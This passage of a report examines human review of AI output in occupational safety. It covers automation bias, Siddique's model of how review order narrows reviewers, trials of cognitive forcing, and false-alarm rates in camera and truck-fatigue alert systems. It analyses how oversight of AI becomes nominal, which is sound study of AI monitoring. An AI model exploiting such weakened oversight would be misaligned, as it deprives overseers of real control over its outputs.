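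Evidence from real work is thinner and less dramatic. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. Clinicians kept fewer than half of these out of the final patient record, where 67 appeared. The study also found 118 consultations in which the existing risk to the patient was fully mitigated. In a later trial with 9,691 patients, treatment failure did not differ significantly between care with and without the AI, so although bad advice got past clinicians, there was no measurable harm on balance.

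### Good advice that people reject

Radiologists in the mammography study also made the opposite error, sometimes choosing the wrong category when the suggestion was correct. Telling reviewers to trust the machine less may therefore not be enough. The figures below assume that the published accuracy with correct suggestions refers to the 28 test images that had them.

| Experience | Correct suggestions rejected | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right overall |
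|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 19% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 18% | 46% | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Very experienced readers did about that well, and less experienced readers did worse. Readers at all levels of experience rejected good advice at nearly the same rate, but the more experienced were better at recognising bad advice.

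The arithmetic behind the table is general. Call the AI's accuracy $a$, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils $r$, and the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer puts right $c$. Accuracy after review is then

$$A = a(1-r) + (1-a)c$$

and review improves on the AI alone only if

$$\frac{c}{r} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

When an AI is right 70% of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if the share of wrong outputs they correct is more than 2.3 times the share of correct outputs they spoil. The ratio must exceed 9 when the AI is right 90% of the time, and 99 when it is right 99% of the time. A reviewer who changes outputs on a hunch therefore does more damage as the AI improves.

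People reject good advice for several reasons. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, cite earlier work in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They also describe "selective adherence", the habit of following advice when it fits one's existing beliefs. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who proposed the idea, found no general tendency to defer to an algorithm, but people followed it more readily when it assessed someone from a negatively stereotyped minority negatively.

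Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave 260 people an algorithm that scored job applicants. Some got a version that was biased against one group of applicants. About 60% of these participants did not report noticing the bias when asked, and those with a more negative attitude towards that group were more likely to miss it. Even so, participants with the biased version changed its scores more than the others changed the unbiased scores. Evidently some people corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern.

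Selective adherence would explain how the same person can defer too much and too little. A supervisor who has thought for ten years that the yard is safe will probably take a low risk score as confirmation and dismiss a high one as oversensitive software, without checking either. This is an inference from studies of hiring and public administration, but nothing about it seems specific to those fields.

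### When the AI is better than its reviewer

Single experiments can't settle how often people and AI do better together, because so much depends on the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation:

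$$g \approx \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

An effect size ($g$) of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). The pair outperformed both when the human was better alone ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone ($g = -0.54$).

In one experiment, people used the same type of AI advice, with the same accuracy, on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, and the mammography figures are consistent with this.

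Most of these experiments predate chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which gave some hope that the problem had gone away. The newest figures are less hopeful. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.35$). Only 171 of the 1,955 results include how the AI performed alone, so the second figure rests on a small part of the data.

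It may also be somewhat too pessimistic. When the human and the AI are about equally good, the higher scorer in a given experiment is the one that got lucky, and the pair is compared with that inflated score. This bias would not explain clear cases like the hotel reviews.

The two meta-analyses differ on whether explanations help. The earlier one found no significant effect on performance, while the later one found that people gained more from AI help, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues call their comparisons between experiments with and without explanations exploratory, because those experiments may also differ in other ways. Jabbour's randomised comparison is better evidence on whether explanations protect people from wrong advice, at least when the explanations are heatmaps.

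If proper measurement shows that the AI is more accurate than its reviewer on a narrow task, routine second-guessing makes results worse, and the reviewer should change an output only for a specific reason. That doesn't justify dropping the reviewer, because an AI that is accurate on a benchmark may be less accurate at a particular loading bay. In the large test on car hazards, even the best model got the safety level wrong more than half the time. Experienced engineers do better on that task, and pairing a person with an AI tends to help when the person is the better of the two.

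The formula also treats all errors as equal, but in safety, leaving out a fatal hazard is far worse than adding an unneeded precaution. A reviewer who adds hazards freely but deletes or downgrades them only with good evidence can therefore be very useful even when the AI is very accurate. The drawback is that this produces some unnecessary measures and a longer document, and people stop reading long risk assessments.

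The reviewer and the AI can also do different parts of the job. In most of the decision tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person usually had the final say. Only three experiments gave them separate parts of the task in advance. Those showed a small positive effect ($g = 0.22$) that could easily be due to chance, but the 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work. In a risk assessment, the AI could check the document against standard lists while the person finds out what happens on site. A person with information the AI lacks can correct more of its errors without wrongly changing more of its correct answers.

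*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI read the applications less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. If this holds generally, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, and a firm can't assume that reviewers who checked last year's model carefully will check this year's as carefully.

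### From clinics to building sites

It is hard to find experiments that give safety inspectors, site managers or workers a mix of right and wrong AI advice and record how they respond, though a few may exist in ergonomics or construction journals. Tests of the models themselves are more common. *SafeBuild-Bench* (2026), for example, tests whether models can name the main hazard in a photograph of a construction site, and in one sample the correct answer is that there is none. Such a benchmark can measure how often the AI is wrong, but not whether a site manager would notice the error.

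*Automating Analysis of Construction Workers Viewing Patterns for Personalized Safety Training* (2018) describes evidence that construction workers, working without AI, often pay attention to one type of hazard and ignore others. This suggests that an AI that covers the neglected types could help them a great deal if they believe it, though they might not, because they are not used to seeing those hazards. An AI that covers only the familiar types would add little and might lead workers to look less carefully at those too.

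The medical results are likely to carry over to safety work. Deference has turned up among students, pilots, radiologists and consultants, so it doesn't depend on anything special about medicine. Safety managers usually review drafts between other duties, which is when people pay less attention to whatever the machine covers. They also get poor feedback. A radiologist may eventually learn about a missed cancer, but a safety manager can sign a bad assessment of a vehicle reversing area and see no accident for years, just as if the assessment had been good.

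In other respects, assessors may be better placed to catch errors than the participants in the experiments were. They rarely have to finish a risk assessment within minutes, and they can ask people who do the job. The experiments also contained far more errors than a good product should, 12 in 40 for the mammograms and three in six for the clinicians, so their totals are a poor guide to how many errors people would miss in practice. In most of the experiments, participants chose from a short list, whereas a written assessment has room for additions. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI pairs did better on tasks that involved creating something than on choices between options. Rating a hazard as "high" or "medium" is still a choice from a short list, so the less favourable results probably apply to that part of the form.

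The biggest difference between the experiments and workplace reviews is how much effort checking takes. In Skitka's simulator, the correct information was on the same screen as the wrong advice, and most students still didn't check it reliably. Checking a draft against the workplace usually means leaving the desk, so reviewers will probably do it even less.

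## How the order of work changes what a reviewer finds

If reviewers rarely leave their desks to check a finished draft, a firm can ask them to assess the job before they see the draft. In AI-first review, the AI writes the assessment and a person then checks it. In human-first review, a person writes an assessment before seeing any AI output, and the AI then checks it for gaps. Both methods can use the same software, the same person and the same final signature.

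Most tools are built for AI-first review so that the AI does the slow part. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, March 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that this is the riskiest of four ways to combine people and AI in safety analysis. The model has several errors and relies on a lot of guesswork, but it is the most explicit account of how the order of work might matter.

### Four ways a draft can narrow a review

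Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way an AI analysis that looks complete narrows the reviewer's own thinking. Even if every line of the analysis is true, the reviewer can miss hazards they would have found alone. Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a value. The loading-bay examples below are added for illustration.

| Mechanism | At the loading bay | Assumed value |
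|---|---|---|
| Framing | The draft is about loading, so the reviewer doesn't think of staff walking to the offices | The reviewer still considers 80% of possible problems |
| Attention spent on verification | The reviewer checks the speed limit, the vests and the banksman's training | 30% of the effort is left for finding anything else |
| Doubt about findings the AI lacks | The reviewer thinks of the walkers but assumes the AI would have listed them if they mattered | The reviewer keeps 70% of such findings |
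| Shortened schedule | The draft took minutes, so the manager allows 24 hours for a job that used to take 40 | 60% of the usual time remains |

For AI-first review with one reviewer, the model is

$$Q = q_{AI} + (1 - q_{AI}) \cdot a \cdot g \cdot q_h$$

Here $Q$ is the expected share of real hazards that appear in the final assessment, $q_{AI}$ is the share that the AI finds, and $q_h$ is the share that the person would find working alone with the usual time. The factor $a$ is the share of that ability left after the first three mechanisms, so $a = 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.168$, and $g$ is the share of the usual time that remains, which is 0.6. The final assessment therefore contains everything the AI found plus a small part of what it missed.

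Siddique assumes that a reviewer working alone finds 85% of hazards ($q_h = 0.85$) and the AI finds 65% ($q_{AI} = 0.65$). When the reviewer checks the AI's output, they find only 8.6% of the hazards it missed, so together they find 68% ($Q = 0.68$), less than the reviewer would find alone. Without the four mechanisms, they would find 95%. In the order in which Siddique applies the mechanisms, attention accounts for 17 of the 27 points lost.

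In the second arrangement, independent assessment, several people and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and someone then merges the lists:

$$Q = 1 - \rho s - (1 - \rho)(1 - q_h)^k (1 - q_{AI})$$

Here $k$ is the number of people, $\rho$ is how strongly their blind spots coincide, and $s$ is the chance that a hazard falls into a shared blind spot. With $k = 3$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $s = 0.4$, the result is 0.88.

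The third arrangement confines the AI to clerical tasks such as formatting or looking up standards:

$$Q = q_h (1 - \varepsilon \delta)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a clerical task turns out to involve real analysis and goes wrong, and $\delta$ is the share of hazards the error would affect. For example, an AI might merge "pedestrians" with "drivers" while tidying a table. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.5$, $Q$ is 0.84, slightly worse than without AI, but Siddique assumes a 30% time saving on clerical work.

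Human-first review is the fourth:

$$Q = q_h + (1 - q_h) \cdot p \cdot (1 - f) \cdot q_{AI}$$

The person accepts a share $p$ of the AI's correct additions, and $f$ is how much the AI follows the person's draft instead of making a fresh assessment. With $p = 0.7$ and $f = 0.3$, $Q$ is 0.90, the best of the four.

### Problems with the model

Nobody has measured these parameters in safety work. Siddique calls them illustrative and asks for controlled studies in which safety engineers work under each arrangement, but says that the qualitative conclusions hold for a wide range of values. That is partly right. When the AI finds 65% of hazards, AI-first review matches the unaided person only if the reviewer keeps at least 67% of their normal ability to find the rest, which is a lot to ask of someone checking a finished document. But the conclusion depends heavily on how many hazards the AI finds.

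The paper gives a break-even point, the AI accuracy at which AI-first review is as good as the person alone:

$$q_{AI} \ge \frac{q_h(1 - ag)}{1 - a g q_h}$$

The formula is correct, but the paper's own values give 0.84, not the printed 0.74. The AI therefore has to be almost as good as the person before AI-first review stops doing harm, which makes the case against it stronger than Siddique states.

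The comparison with independent assessment is unfair in two ways. First, it favors independent assessment by setting a score of 0.88 from three people against a baseline of 0.85 from one. By the same formula, those three people would score about 0.878 without any AI, so the AI adds roughly a tenth of a percentage point and nearly all the gain comes from the extra people. Second, it puts independent assessment at a disadvantage, because only this formula penalizes shared blind spots. Under it, one person without AI would score 0.775, not 0.85, and adding an independent AI would raise that to 0.84. An independent AI could therefore add nearly seven points for a firm with one safety professional, but the published comparison doesn't show this.

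The formula for human-first review favors it, because the total starts at $q_h$ and can only rise. The formula assumes that the person keeps everything they found, never accepts a bad suggestion and has the full 40 hours. If the manager cut the person's time by the same 40%, with the same effect, the first pass would find 51% of the hazards and the AI would bring the total to 67%, slightly worse than AI-first review on the same schedule. Much of the gap between 0.68 and 0.90 therefore comes from assuming that only AI-first reviewers are hurried.

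The model also leaves out things that matter to a safety manager. It includes no false hazards, so deleting a nonsensical one doesn't improve a reviewer's result. It ignores severity, so overlooking a footpath behind reversing trucks counts the same as overlooking a trip hazard in the office. And it assumes that AI-first reviewers keep every correct AI finding, although people in the experiments on deference often rejected good advice.

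### What second readers did with an AI's marks

A mammography study allows a rough check of some of these assumptions. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review 220 women's mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. These second readers could confirm or dismiss the marks, or add their own.

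The second reader found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed, or 38%, whereas Siddique's values would predict 8.6%. The comparison is imperfect because some of those misses were by human first readers, nobody shortened the radiologists' schedule, and 95 cancers among 220 women would put anyone on alert. Still, a first reader's miss reduced the second reader's chance of finding the cancer a good deal less than in the model. The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI, as first reader, had correctly marked, so reviewers don't keep every true finding.

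Reviewing the AI's marks raised sensitivity only from 83.6% to 85.2%, while specificity, the share of healthy breasts correctly cleared, rose from 71.5% to 79.5%. The reviewers mainly removed false alarms, which Siddique's model doesn't count. When a radiologist had read first, a second reader raised sensitivity from 84.3% to 90.7%. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mostly because this AI raised many false alarms at the threshold the researchers chose.

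Second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when Sossavi and colleagues told them whether a person or an AI had made the marks, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. A firm can easily do the same by labelling the lines of an assessment that the AI wrote.

### A good result with nominal oversight

Siddique doesn't work through the case of a much stronger AI. The illustrative figures below use the formulas for that case, with all his other values unchanged.

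| Hazards the AI finds | After AI-first review | Added by the reviewer | After human-first review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 4.3 points | 89% |
| 65% | 68% | 3.0 points | 90% |
| 80% | 82% | 1.7 points | 91% |
| 95% | 95.4% | 0.4 points | 92% |

In the last row, AI-first review performs ten points better than the unaided person, and also better than human-first review. The two orders perform equally well when the AI finds about 91% of hazards. The assessments have improved, but the oversight has become nominal, because the reviewer adds only one hazard in about 230 and misses more than nine out of ten of those that the AI missed.

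A firm that looks only at the quality of its finished assessments would conclude that its oversight works well, but the weakness would show when the AI assesses a site unlike those it handles well. If the AI found half the hazards there, the final assessment would contain 54% of them, although the person who signed it could have found 85% alone. Siddique points out that a hazard table based on careful human analysis can look identical to an AI's list that somebody skimmed, so an inspector would have to ask who found which hazards and in what order.

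The last row is more likely for some tasks than for others. The AI tool in the Italian study came close to it with the firm's own documents, but the models in the large test on car hazards did much worse.

### Experiments on deciding first

Human-first review is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a technique that interrupts quick judgments and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these techniques to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

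The standard experiment on ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion is in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

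| | No AI | AI shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy people lost when the AI was wrong. It didn't raise accuracy overall, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than simply waiting. It also suggests that writing down an answer first offers limited protection against following a wrong AI. If participants who decided first began with about the same accuracy as people without AI, many must have chosen the right ingredient and then dropped it when the AI disagreed.

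People with a high "need for cognition", meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, gained more from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%. The rate among the others rose from 3% to 6%, but this increase was not significant. Forcing may therefore do least for the people who are most likely to skim a draft. It has also failed in at least one professional setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

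*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that is the closest test of the two orders in professional work. Seventy American doctors worked on diagnostic cases based on real patients, with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group saw the AI's analysis first, while the other wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, then gave them to the AI and revised.

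Doctors in the AI-first group scored 85% and those in the human-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). Doctors without AI scored 75%. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient.

This result is roughly consistent with Siddique's formulas, because the AI alone scored 87%, well above the unaided doctors. With an AI at 0.87 and a person at 0.75, his formulas give 0.88 for AI-first review and 0.86 for human-first, the same order as in the trial and a similar gap. The match is weak evidence, because the trial scored reasoning rather than the share of hazards found. The trial also didn't separate the cases in which the AI was wrong, where human-first review should help most. It does show that having the person decide first has no automatic advantage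 when the AI is the stronger of the two.

The trial also showed that the person's answers can influence the AI's in human-first review. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, this analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. Siddique calls this reverse anchoring. An AI that has just read that the main hazards are trucks, slings and forklifts is likely to list the same ones. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may do better, but a simple precaution is to run the AI on the site information without the person's draft and compare the two lists afterwards.

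### When people stick to their first answer

A human-first order could also make people stubborn. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, their evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100% before the software shows them any AI output. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or entrenches the accountants' own mistakes.

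There is some evidence that entrenchment is a real problem. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos. When the AI disagreed with a person's initial answer and was right, the person switched only 34% of the time. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Replacing the 70% assumed in Siddique's human-first formula with 34% lowers the result from 0.90 to 0.87. The 34% figure may be too low here, since adding a hazard to a list is easier than admitting that an answer was wrong.

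Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI each decide independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person AI advice, and at least slightly better in all ten datasets. The researchers calculated the result by combining answers that people had already given, so the study did not test the procedure on a working team. As with Siddique's three reviewers, some of the gain presumably comes from the extra person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases. The procedure worked best with a skilled tiebreaker, which suggests reserving senior staff for the disagreements.

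This procedure has a serious drawback for risk assessment. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than ordinary AI advice, because the tiebreaker often made the same mistake as the AI. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A vote also suits yes-or-no diagnoses better than lists of hazards. If the safety professional lists people crossing the yard as a hazard and the AI doesn't, that hazard should stay on the list without a vote, which merging the two lists would allow.

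The AI can also help without showing its answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw an AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. A second group, who worked through smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this overreliance. But on questions that the AI got right, they scored 25 points lower than the first group. Hiding the AI's answer prevents deference but loses most of the AI's help, much as in Siddique's clerical arrangement.

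In all these experiments, people had the same information whichever order they worked in. At a workplace, the order may change what information they collect. Someone who starts with a blank form has to walk round the yard or ask the stores department about deliveries, while someone who starts with a finished draft can sign it without doing either. This is probably the best argument for human-first review in occupational safety, though no experiment has tested it. The argument fails if the person just copies last year's form.

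### Time, cost and shortened schedules

Human-first review usually takes longer. In the trial with doctors, it took 688 seconds per case compared with 631, but the difference wasn't significant. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became significant. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled older studies of lung scans and found that radiologists who read the scan before seeing the AI's marks took about 78 seconds longer than without AI. Those who saw the marks from the start took about 11 seconds less than without AI. Neither result was significant, and each came from only two or three studies.

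Having a person and an AI assess independently need not take more time overall if the AI replaces a second person. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, using AI as one of two independent readers would have reduced total reading time by 32% and found more cancers, although the number of cases that needed arbitration rose by 60%. This saving depends on already having two people read every scan, and few employers pay two people to assess the same workplace.

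Users may also dislike the extra effort. In the meal experiment, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. By contrast, 95% of doctors in the human-first group and 96% in the AI-first group said they would use the tool in their daily work. But they had volunteered for a study of AI, so they were probably more patient with it than a site manager with a backlog would be.

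The extra time a firm spends on having reviewers see the evidence first may not make them better at judging without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which 552 adults practised judging health claims, some seeing the AI's answer first and others the evidence first. When they judged new claims without AI about eight days later, the evidence-first group did no better than the AI-first group, and if anything slightly worse.

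Most firms are under pressure to spend less time on the analysis. In Siddique's account, management has good reason to shorten the schedule because the AI drafts an analysis in minutes, and sees no reason to stop because the finished document doesn't show which hazards are missing. People also speed up without being told to. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, a study of brain scans, radiologists' mean reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds when they had AI support. They also found 97% of the aneurysms instead of 88%, so less time doesn't always mean worse work, although Siddique's formula assumes it does.

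Hurrying does seem to change how people use advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate, with a time limit on half of the images. A common measure of how far advice moves somebody is the weight of advice:

$$\omega = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

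where $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final estimate. A safety professional who rates a risk at 20 out of 25, sees the AI's rating of 10 and settles on 15 has a weight of 0.5. A firm can calculate this only if the person writes down a rating before seeing the AI's, which is a practical reason to work human-first at least some of the time.

Using a related statistical method, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Wrong advice overturned a correct initial judgment about 7% of the time. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. The AI still improved accuracy overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did to experts working alone. In Siddique's terms, $a$ and $g$ are not separate quantities, because cutting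 the schedule leaves the reviewer less time to look for missing hazards and probably also makes the reviewer lean more on the draft.

Few firms could afford a full human-first assessment of every task. Siddique recommends choosing the arrangement for each activity separately. A firm could let the AI draft the office assessment while someone inspects the loading bay with a blank form. But if the firm uses the AI's risk scores to decide which tasks people assess first, a hazard that the AI underrates will also get the lighter review.

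## Supervising cameras, sensors and alerts in real time

An alert from a camera or sensor can't wait until a manager has time, as a drafted risk assessment can, because the hazard is already there and the person on the loop may have only seconds to act. How well this oversight works depends largely on how many alerts arrive and how many are false.

Most of the field evidence comes from trucks and mines. Huber, Anzengruber-Tanase and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating User Safety Aspects of AI-Based Systems in Industrial Occupational Safety*, reviewed 20 research papers on wearables, cameras and other sensors that monitor or assist industrial workers. They note that industry still uses advanced AI mainly in pilots.

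### One alert, step by step

*Emerging Technologies Driver Monitoring* (Wishart and Barrett, 2022) reports on an eight-month Australian pilot in which 11 organisations used in-cab sensors to watch for tired or distracted truck drivers. An alert in such a system goes through six steps, and human oversight can fail at each one.

1. Detection. Sensors track the driver's eyelids, blinking and head position. If they can't find the face, there is no alert for anyone to check, and the system reports the problem only after ten minutes.
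2. Threshold. The system registers a fatigue event when the driver's eyes stay closed for 1.5 seconds at 10 km/h or more. At 100 km/h, the truck travels about 42 metres in that time. If the eyes close for 1.4 seconds, nobody hears about it.
3. Message. An alarm sounds and the seat vibrates, but the driver may not respond. In *Developing an EEG-based on-line closed-loop lapse detection and mitigation system*, a simulator study with 11 people, warning sounds did not always rouse drivers whose attention had lapsed.
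4. Check. Staff at a 24-hour operations centre review the event and class it as real or false. They can be wrong, and organisations in the pilot complained that the criteria were unclear.
5. Intervention. If the staff confirm fatigue, they contact the company. It can then call the driver and start a fatigue management plan, as Monash University's *World-first study tests distraction and fatigue in drivers* describes for a similar system. The pilot found delays in returning calls and emails. When the Australian truck regulator NHVR interviewed companies that use these systems, they asked for standard operating practices, so some were probably unsure how to respond.
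6. Record. The event goes into the company's files, where a manager may or may not look at it. Transport Topics' *Fleets Turn to In-Cab Driver Coaching to Boost Safety Through Instant Feedback* describes a feature from the vendor Samsara that lets managers choose how many in-cab alerts a driver can get before the dashboard shows a need for coaching. Drivers get a chance to correct themselves, but below the limit no manager gets involved.

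The driver, the reviewer and the manager each handle part of the alert, so each can easily assume somebody else has dealt with it.

The pilot's systems recorded 287,770 events, and 73% of them were false. Fatigue alerts were the least reliable. The in-cab equipment classed about 141,700 events as fatigue. Reviewers judged 83% of these false, reclassified most of the rest as distraction, and confirmed only 2,820 (2%) as fatigue.

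Human review of the alerts was clearly useful to the companies. Fatigue alerts outnumbered distraction alerts before review, but reviewers confirmed about 12 cases of distraction for every case of fatigue. The difference matters because a sleepy driver needs rest, while a driver who keeps looking at a phone needs to be talked to about it. But the alarm in the cab sounds before anyone reviews the event, so drivers still heard every false alarm.

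Drivers found the false alarms distracting and frustrating, and several resigned over the technology. Those who stayed seemed to set off fewer false alarms over time, but interviewees suggested that these drivers had simply learned the thresholds. A distraction alert went off after a driver looked away for four seconds, so drivers could avoid it by looking away for three seconds at a time.

### Why an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts

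When real violations are rare, even a small error rate on harmless observations produces more false alerts than real ones. Let $p$ be the share of observations that show a real violation, $s$ the share of violations that the system detects, and $f$ the share of harmless observations that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a warehouse's cameras make 10,000 observations a day and 1% of them show a real violation, such as someone walking in a forklift lane. The system detects 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. Each day it raises 95 real alerts and 495 false ones. The table shows this case and three variations, assuming 30 seconds to check each alert.

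| Case | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Checking time | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false flags | 590 | 16% | 4 h 55 min | 5 |
| 0.5% false flags | 145 | 66% | 1 h 12 min | 5 |
| 0.5% false flags, but only 80% of violations detected | 130 | 62% | 1 h 5 min | 20 |
| 5% false flags, and violations fall to 0.1% | 509 | 2% | 4 h 15 min | 0 or 1 |

A vendor could truthfully call the first system 95% accurate. But checking its alerts would take nearly five hours a day, which a supervisor with other duties doesn't have, and someone who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 84% of the time. The supervisor learns from experience that checking rarely turns anything up, and so dismisses the 95 real alerts as quickly as the false ones.

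Cutting false flags to 0.5% makes the job manageable. The simplest way to do this is to raise the alert threshold, but that usually makes the system miss more hazards, as in the third row. A better model or camera position may reduce false flags without increasing misses.

In the last row, the safety programme has succeeded in cutting violations by 90%, but the supervisor still gets 509 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. If a firm never revisits the thresholds it set when it installed the cameras, its staff may therefore take the alerts less and less seriously as the site becomes safer.

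Some alerts are correct but useless because the worker already knows about the hazard, as when a banksman is standing near a reversing truck. *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings* describes a virtual experiment on construction work in which accounting for what workers had already noticed reduced unnecessary alarms. According to the study, this should reduce alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many alarms. The risk is that a worker may forget a truck they noticed a minute ago.

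A system with few false alerts creates a different problem, because it gives the supervisor little reason to look beyond the alerts. In the second row, two thirds of the alerts are real, so the supervisor has good reason to take them seriously. But the five missed violations are among the 9,855 observations that the system did not flag, about one in 1,970. At 30 seconds per observation, it would take more than 16 hours on average to find one. Students in the flight simulator often missed events that their aid failed to announce, even though they only had to glance at a gauge. A supervisor who clears all 145 alerts will have a perfect log however many violations the system missed.

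Fatigue detection products can miss a great deal. NRMA's *The best safety systems to prevent driver fatigue* (2025), from an Australian motoring organisation, summarises tests of several detectors on a closed track. Subaru's built-in system detected only about 10% of severe driving impairment events, such as near-crashes. A steering wheel that measures heart rate lost so much data when drivers moved their hands that it never raised a heart-rate-based fatigue alarm, although their driving was visibly impaired. To a driver or fleet manager, the lack of alarms would have looked the same as if the drivers were alert.

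### Whether the alarm or the coaching helps

NIOSH researchers tested warning lights with and without coaching. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites of two American companies for about two years. In one period, a light in the cab flashed yellow or red after harsh braking, swerving or similar manoeuvres. In another, supervisors also coached drivers using videos of their risky driving. Two groups of sites had both periods, in opposite orders, and a control group had neither.

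With lights and coaching, the odds that a recorded clip showed seriously risky driving fell to about half the level expected from the control group's trend (odds ratio 0.52, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.82). With lights alone, the difference from the control group could be due to chance (0.86, interval 0.51 to 1.43). No group had coaching without lights, so it is unclear whether the lights added anything. The difference from the control group was larger after the feedback stopped (0.27), which suggests that drivers had changed their habits, although the interval is wide (0.12 to 0.60).

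Even among the clips with a clear view, 55% showed no risky behaviour, partly because the researchers had made the trigger more sensitive than usual. The vendor's staff watched the clips first and flagged the serious ones, so supervisors didn't have to search for them. Of the drivers who had at least one serious event in the coaching period, 88% had a logged coaching session, but at one site only 52% did. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) covers a Virginia Tech study in which coaching had more effect when it took place within a week of the event.

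Coaching also depends on what triggers the camera. In Bell's study, the trigger was mainly a sudden movement of the vehicle, so a driver who used a phone while driving smoothly might never appear in a clip. The vendor knew that drivers learn to "drive softer" and periodically adjusted the trigger for the clips used in coaching. The camera's view was at least partly blocked in 16% of all sampled clips. The study measured risky driving but not collisions, which the vendor did not score because of liability concerns, so it doesn't show how many injuries coaching prevents.

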